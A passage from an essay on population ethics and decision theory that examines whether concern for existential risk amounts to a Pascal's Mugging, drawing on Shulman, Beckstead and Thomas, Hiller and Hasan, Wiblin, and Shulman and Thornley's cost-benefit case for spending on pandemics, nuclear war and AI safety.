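Two principles rule this out. The first is that we should treat two choices alike if every person involved in either faces the same chances under both. The second is that we should treat them alike if, however chance turns out, they differ only in who gets what. Together, they let us replace uncertainty with a larger population. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20 extra lives becomes a universe with a billion branches, each containing its own copies of the people in that outcome, and one branch has the extra lives. With no uncertainty left, the total utilitarian must add up the welfare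 in every branch. The sum is a billion times the expected total, so she ranks options by expected total welfare after all.

The same reasoning turns average utilitarianism into the second method in the table, which divides expected total welfare by expected population. This view is not fanatical about extinction, because if future people would be as happy as present people, their chance of existing doesn't affect the average. It can still give unlikely people great weight when their quality of life is at stake. With ten billion people alive and 10^11 more in expectation, raising every future person's welfare by one unit is worth as much as raising every living person's by ten. The first method is more extreme because, as Gustafsson and Mogensen point out, it gives any possible life, however improbable, the same weight as a certain one.

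Thomas also examines the view that we should minimise harm, where creating a bad life counts as a harm and failing to create a good one does not. Since any child might have a bad life, this view implies that we should not have children unless they benefit others. Because it sets no upper limit on harm, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a certain harm to people alive now.

### When only necessary people count

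In a 2014 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman argued that average views can give overwhelming weight to large future populations when the average includes creatures we can no longer affect. Suppose that 10^15 past creatures had an average welfare of 1. Adding 10^12 people with a welfare of 100 raises the overall average by about 0.1, while adding ten times as many raises it by almost 1, so the gain grows nearly in proportion to the number of people added, much as it would for a total utilitarian. Without the past creatures, the average would be 100 in both cases. Shulman noted that earlier hominids, and especially non-human animals, greatly outnumber the present generation. Gustafsson and Mogensen's assembly includes past people, so their average principle is also subject to this effect, though less so if the assembly leaves out animals.

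In a post of 30 November 2019 on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman answered people who leave potential people out entirely. He discussed a person-affecting view on which only "necessary people" count, those who will exist whatever we choose. The philosopher Michael Plant had used this view to argue for focusing on the short term, because almost anything we do changes who is born later. Shulman replied that the number of necessary people, or the length of their lives, could be astronomical, and gave three reasons.

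The first is life extension. People alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, and might also think faster. Second, distant aliens might exist. Our influence can't travel faster than light, so aliens born before it reaches them will exist whatever we choose. If they live long enough, our descendants could eventually help or harm them. Finally, one person might become many, for example if a computer ran several copies of her mind. If each copy counts as a continuation of someone alive now, the number of necessary people could grow without limit. But copying would make little difference if it amounts to the person's death, as some philosophers think.

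Shulman acknowledged that the argument from aliens depends on uncertain physics and biology, and that the stakes would be lower than if potential people counted. The argument from life extension is the strongest of the three because it needs no aliens and no theory of personal identity. Shulman quoted Bostrom's suggestion that it would be overconfident to put the chance of some living people benefiting from space settlement below about 1%. If success meant a billion years of life, a 1% chance would be worth ten million years in expectation. Bostrom thought the average person would otherwise lose about 40 years to sudden extinction. Nearly all of a living person's stake in preventing extinction would then rest on an unlikely outcome of immense value, which puts her closer to Pascal's position than a party who might never exist is.

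## Whether concern for existential risk is a Pascal's Mugging

Balfour's mugger meets Pascal's descendant in a pub and shows him papers suggesting that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for about a century, ten quadrillion (10^16) people could still be born.

The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone within a few years. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy another pint. Pascal puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability of the brewery story at one in a million. The probability that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion, and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving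 ten quadrillion lives has an expected value of ten lives.

Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days. The mugger says 200, which is too low by a factor of ten, and Pascal buys the pint.

This challenges people who work on existential risk more strongly than Bostrom's story does, because they accept the same facts about the future and often do the same multiplication. It also applies to everything they do. For example, the mugger warns Pascal not to drive to a shop near an important diplomatic building, because he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

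The philosopher Bernard Williams had already compared Rawls with Pascal in *Rawls and Pascal's wager*, a chapter of his book *Moral Luck* (1981). He noted that both draw momentous moral conclusions from an argument about rational choice under uncertainty. He concluded that Rawls' argument shares some of the wager's faults, starts from "even less enticing" premises, and uses an unconvincing decision theory.

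Pascal's wager and Rawls' maximin rule are similar in that neither is sensitive to probability. The wager favours belief however unlikely God is, provided the chance isn't zero, and maximin protects the worst-off position however unlikely a party is to occupy it. Giving the parties probabilities, as Harsanyi did, fixes this but also exposes them to Pascal's Mugging.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

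Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that Pascal can't easily refuse to let such small chances decide what he does. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

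| Trades made | Happy years, if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three properties: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. On a *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the whole series of trades is worth making. On a *timid* theory, one of the trades is not worth making, however large a finite number of years the devil offers. On a *non-transitive* theory, each trade is worth making but the last ticket is not better than the first, which violates the principle that if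 X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.

Someone who maximises expected value can avoid recklessness only if there is a limit to how good things can get. Total utilitarianism has no such limit. Ordinary risk aversion may not help, because even if a cautious person treated a one-in-a-trillion chance as one in a trillion trillion, the devil could compensate by offering a larger prize.

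Timidity has strange results of its own. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred will save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the unlucky prize to 998. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and the unlucky win saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, but on a timid theory the final raffle may be no better than the first.

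A limit on value also makes our decisions depend on what happens in distant places we can't affect. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies, total value might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then be worth almost nothing. That seems at least as hard to accept as paying the mugger.

Recklessness has other problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Also, if someone is unsure which theory of value is correct and weighs the theories by expected utility, giving any credence at all to a reckless theory makes her reckless.

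*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by the paradox, suggests that we stop using formal decision theory where it leads to bad results. People managed without it for most of history. Abandoning it in such cases would let Pascal keep his money, but he would still need another way to decide which of the devil's trades to refuse.

### Caution behind the veil

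Timidity does not support Shulman's July argument, in which the parties disregard population because their chances of existing are negligible. In the earlier example, policy B gives a party a better chance of the same good life than policy A does, so she should prefer B however cautious she is.

Being cautious doesn't help her avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. Policy C gives her 10,000 times the chance of existing that policy A does, with a life a thousandth as good. Cautious people tend to prefer smaller prizes at better odds, so caution makes C more attractive.

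She could still discount both chances entirely. Beckstead and Thomas trace discounting to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. They object that it fails when every outcome's probability is below the threshold. For example, an even chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely.

Their improved version uses extreme, improbable outcomes only to break ties. But behind this veil all policies tie, because a party will almost certainly never exist under any of them. In the formal version of their rule, the tie-breaker compares expected values, and B's is 10,000 times A's, as it is for a total utilitarian. So even the best form of discounting doesn't give the parties a reason to ignore population. For that, they need to care about something besides their own chances, as the May post allows.

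### Whether the probabilities are really tiny

Others deny that existential risk work depends on tiny probabilities in any objectionable way. In 2012 Robert Wiblin compared it with electoral politics in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. A voter or campaigner is very unlikely to change an election's result, but people don't usually accuse her of falling for a Pascal's Mugging. He concluded that there is no reason to dismiss expected-value calculations about existential risk.

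Suppose a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $1,000. The total benefit is $300 billion, so her vote is worth $30,000 in expectation. If a career spent reducing existential risk had the same chance of preventing extinction, it would save 800 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

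These odds are 100 million times better than those Pascal gives the mugger in the pub. The two cases also differ in an important way when many people act. Millions of votes decide an election even though each one rarely matters. Similarly, a large programme has a good chance of preventing a pandemic even if one researcher may have little. But the mugger's story would be no more likely to be true if everyone in the pub bought him a pint.

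The comparison is weaker as evidence about the size of the risks. Elections happen often, so we can count how many were close. We have no similar record of extinctions that people narrowly prevented, and a made-up small probability is easier to doubt than one based on past results. Wiblin therefore needs independent evidence that the risks are substantial and that people can reduce them.

It also concerns a different probability from the one in Shulman's July post. Even if a government could prevent extinction with certainty, a party who might be any of 10^30 potential people would have almost no chance of existing.

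### Whether rival chances cancel out

Pascal might also say that the larger the mugger's promise, the less likely he is to keep it. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let him try this in a new version of Bostrom's dialogue. He puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss at

1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000))

However large *x* is, the promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by introducing his boss, who has 2^*x* other people silently making the same promise. The expected value now grows without limit as *x* increases. Pascal can choose a formula that makes the probability shrink faster, but the mugger complains that Pascal is picking probabilities to get the answer he wants.

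Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, which says that some other god might reward unbelief. A stranger points out that one of the people in the alley might give Pascal just as much bliss for *refusing* to hand over his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to the remote possibilities on only one side.

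They add that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against his claim to have magical powers. Someone who could give people quadrillions of happy days would have little need to rob anyone, so Pascal should find the claim less likely after hearing it from a mugger.

This doesn't mean that one can ignore small probabilities in general. If Pascal thinks the mugger may hit him, he can divide that danger into countless possible moments, each with a minuscule probability of a blow. He should still step back, because that makes a blow less likely at every moment. For the same reason, he should take into account the slight harm that his car's emissions may do to the climate.

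Balfour's Pascal tries a similar reply. He suggests that the shop farther from the diplomatic building has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. The mugger agrees that one can invent such stories about either shop but denies that they balance exactly. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a probability difference of only 10^-16 is worth a life.

Hiller and Hasan can reply that Pascal's evidence is what matters, and it favours neither shop. They say their argument answers Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, though they think some of his risks are. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves Pascal vulnerable whenever he has even slight evidence for one side. It also means the argument doesn't apply to serious work on existential risk, since nobody thinks that developing vaccines is as likely to cause a deadly pandemic as to stop one.

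A party's chances of existing do not cancel out either, because a larger population gives her extra chances and a smaller one has nothing to offset them.

### Shulman's later case

Shulman later argued for reducing existential risk on grounds that don't depend on potential people. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, a 2021 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that disasters could kill billions of people now alive and that we can reduce the danger at a reasonable cost. One of his examples was the American programme to track asteroids and comets.

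Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in a million centuries, and that losing civilisation would cost more than a year of GDP. If a year of world output is $100 trillion, removing even a one-in-a-million risk per century is worth at least $100 million a century, so spending that much on it would be ordinary prudence.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, extend this reasoning to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the coming century they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five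 in nine people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety. They compare this cost with the value that American agencies put on saving a life, which is based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death.

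| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of saving one life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

On the cautious assumptions, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so it is worth the money even if future generations are given no weight.

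The cut in risk is the least certain figure. To make 0.1 percentage points plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment explains what the number means but gives little evidence for it. If the true figure were 0.05 percentage points, the programme would fail the cautious test, though it would still pass easily on the more generous assumptions.

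A package can also pass the test while some of its parts fail. Shulman and Thornley note that measures can make one another less useful. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. They use this to argue that spending beyond their programme would achieve little more, but the same reasoning applies to the later items within the programme.

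Smaller countries have a weaker case for acting alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and puts a lower value on saving a life, around £2 million. On a cautious estimate, the benefit to Britain would be well under $100 billion, far less than the programme costs. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost, which would justify even more expensive measures, but they would first have to agree on who pays.

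### How large Shulman thinks the risk from AI is

Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley expect such AI sooner than Ord does, but say their estimate of the risk is closer to his than to the 5% given by the median researcher in a 2022 survey. A risk of roughly one in ten is far higher than the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's Mugging.

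Any one person can still make only a small difference. Suppose a $400 billion programme cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If risk falls in proportion to spending, a donor who gives $4,000 lowers the probability by one in 100 billion. But with five billion lives at stake, the programme saves one life per $80,000 in expectation, and the government that runs it has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. This supports Wiblin's comparison with voting.

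Cost-benefit analysis doesn't rule out paying a mugger, however. At $11.8 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $3.9 quadrillion. Balfour's one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them is worth $3.90, which is more than the price of a £2 pint. But the mugger can't raise his offer by promising more future people, because the method gives them no weight of their own. If Pascal thought the story a hundred times less likely, the chance would be worth about four cents, too little to justify paying.

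### Future people as the concern of the living

Shulman and Thornley don't base their argument on future people because they think doing so "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth making for a tiny cut in existential risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents can never leave, and voters would not put up with this for long.

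They would instead let future people count through the preferences of people alive today. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. There is some reason to expect such support. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences.

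Potential people thus get the same kind of indirect protection that Gauthier offered animals. Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the long-term future to make their case to the public, but not to push governments beyond what citizens will pay for. One objection is that good leaders sometimes act ahead of public opinion, as some did when they abolished slavery. This is fair against a strict rule, but less persuasive when the proposed sacrifice is enormous and the benefit very unlikely.

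This case makes the argument from the original position unnecessary for most practical purposes. People who know they exist have enough reason to pay for pandemic defences and AI safety, whatever they think about potential people. The case doesn't repair the July argument, because it doesn't show what parties who might never exist should choose. It does somewhat strengthen the super-original position of the May post, because a party who wants to prevent extinction can now support a programme with a reasonable chance of success.

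In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shulman warned that if utilitarians had absolute power, most forms of utilitarianism would call for outcomes ruinous to almost everyone now alive. One of his examples was "playing double-or-nothing with the universe until it is destroyed with probability 1".

Suppose each bet has a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value rises by 2% each time, so a utilitarian who maximises expected value without limit keeps betting. After 100 bets, the expected value is about seven times its starting level, but the chance that anything is left is less than one in 10^29.

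If doubling the value means doubling the number of people, the parties in the super-original position would also take these bets, since each one slightly improves their overall chance of existing, but people already alive would refuse. Shulman argues that human morality includes ways of getting along with people who want different things, as well as a ranking of outcomes. Most people therefore have reason to keep any form of utilitarianism from gaining absolute power. He adds that many utilitarians also have reason to accept something less frightening, because they may achieve more of what they value if they don't threaten everyone else.
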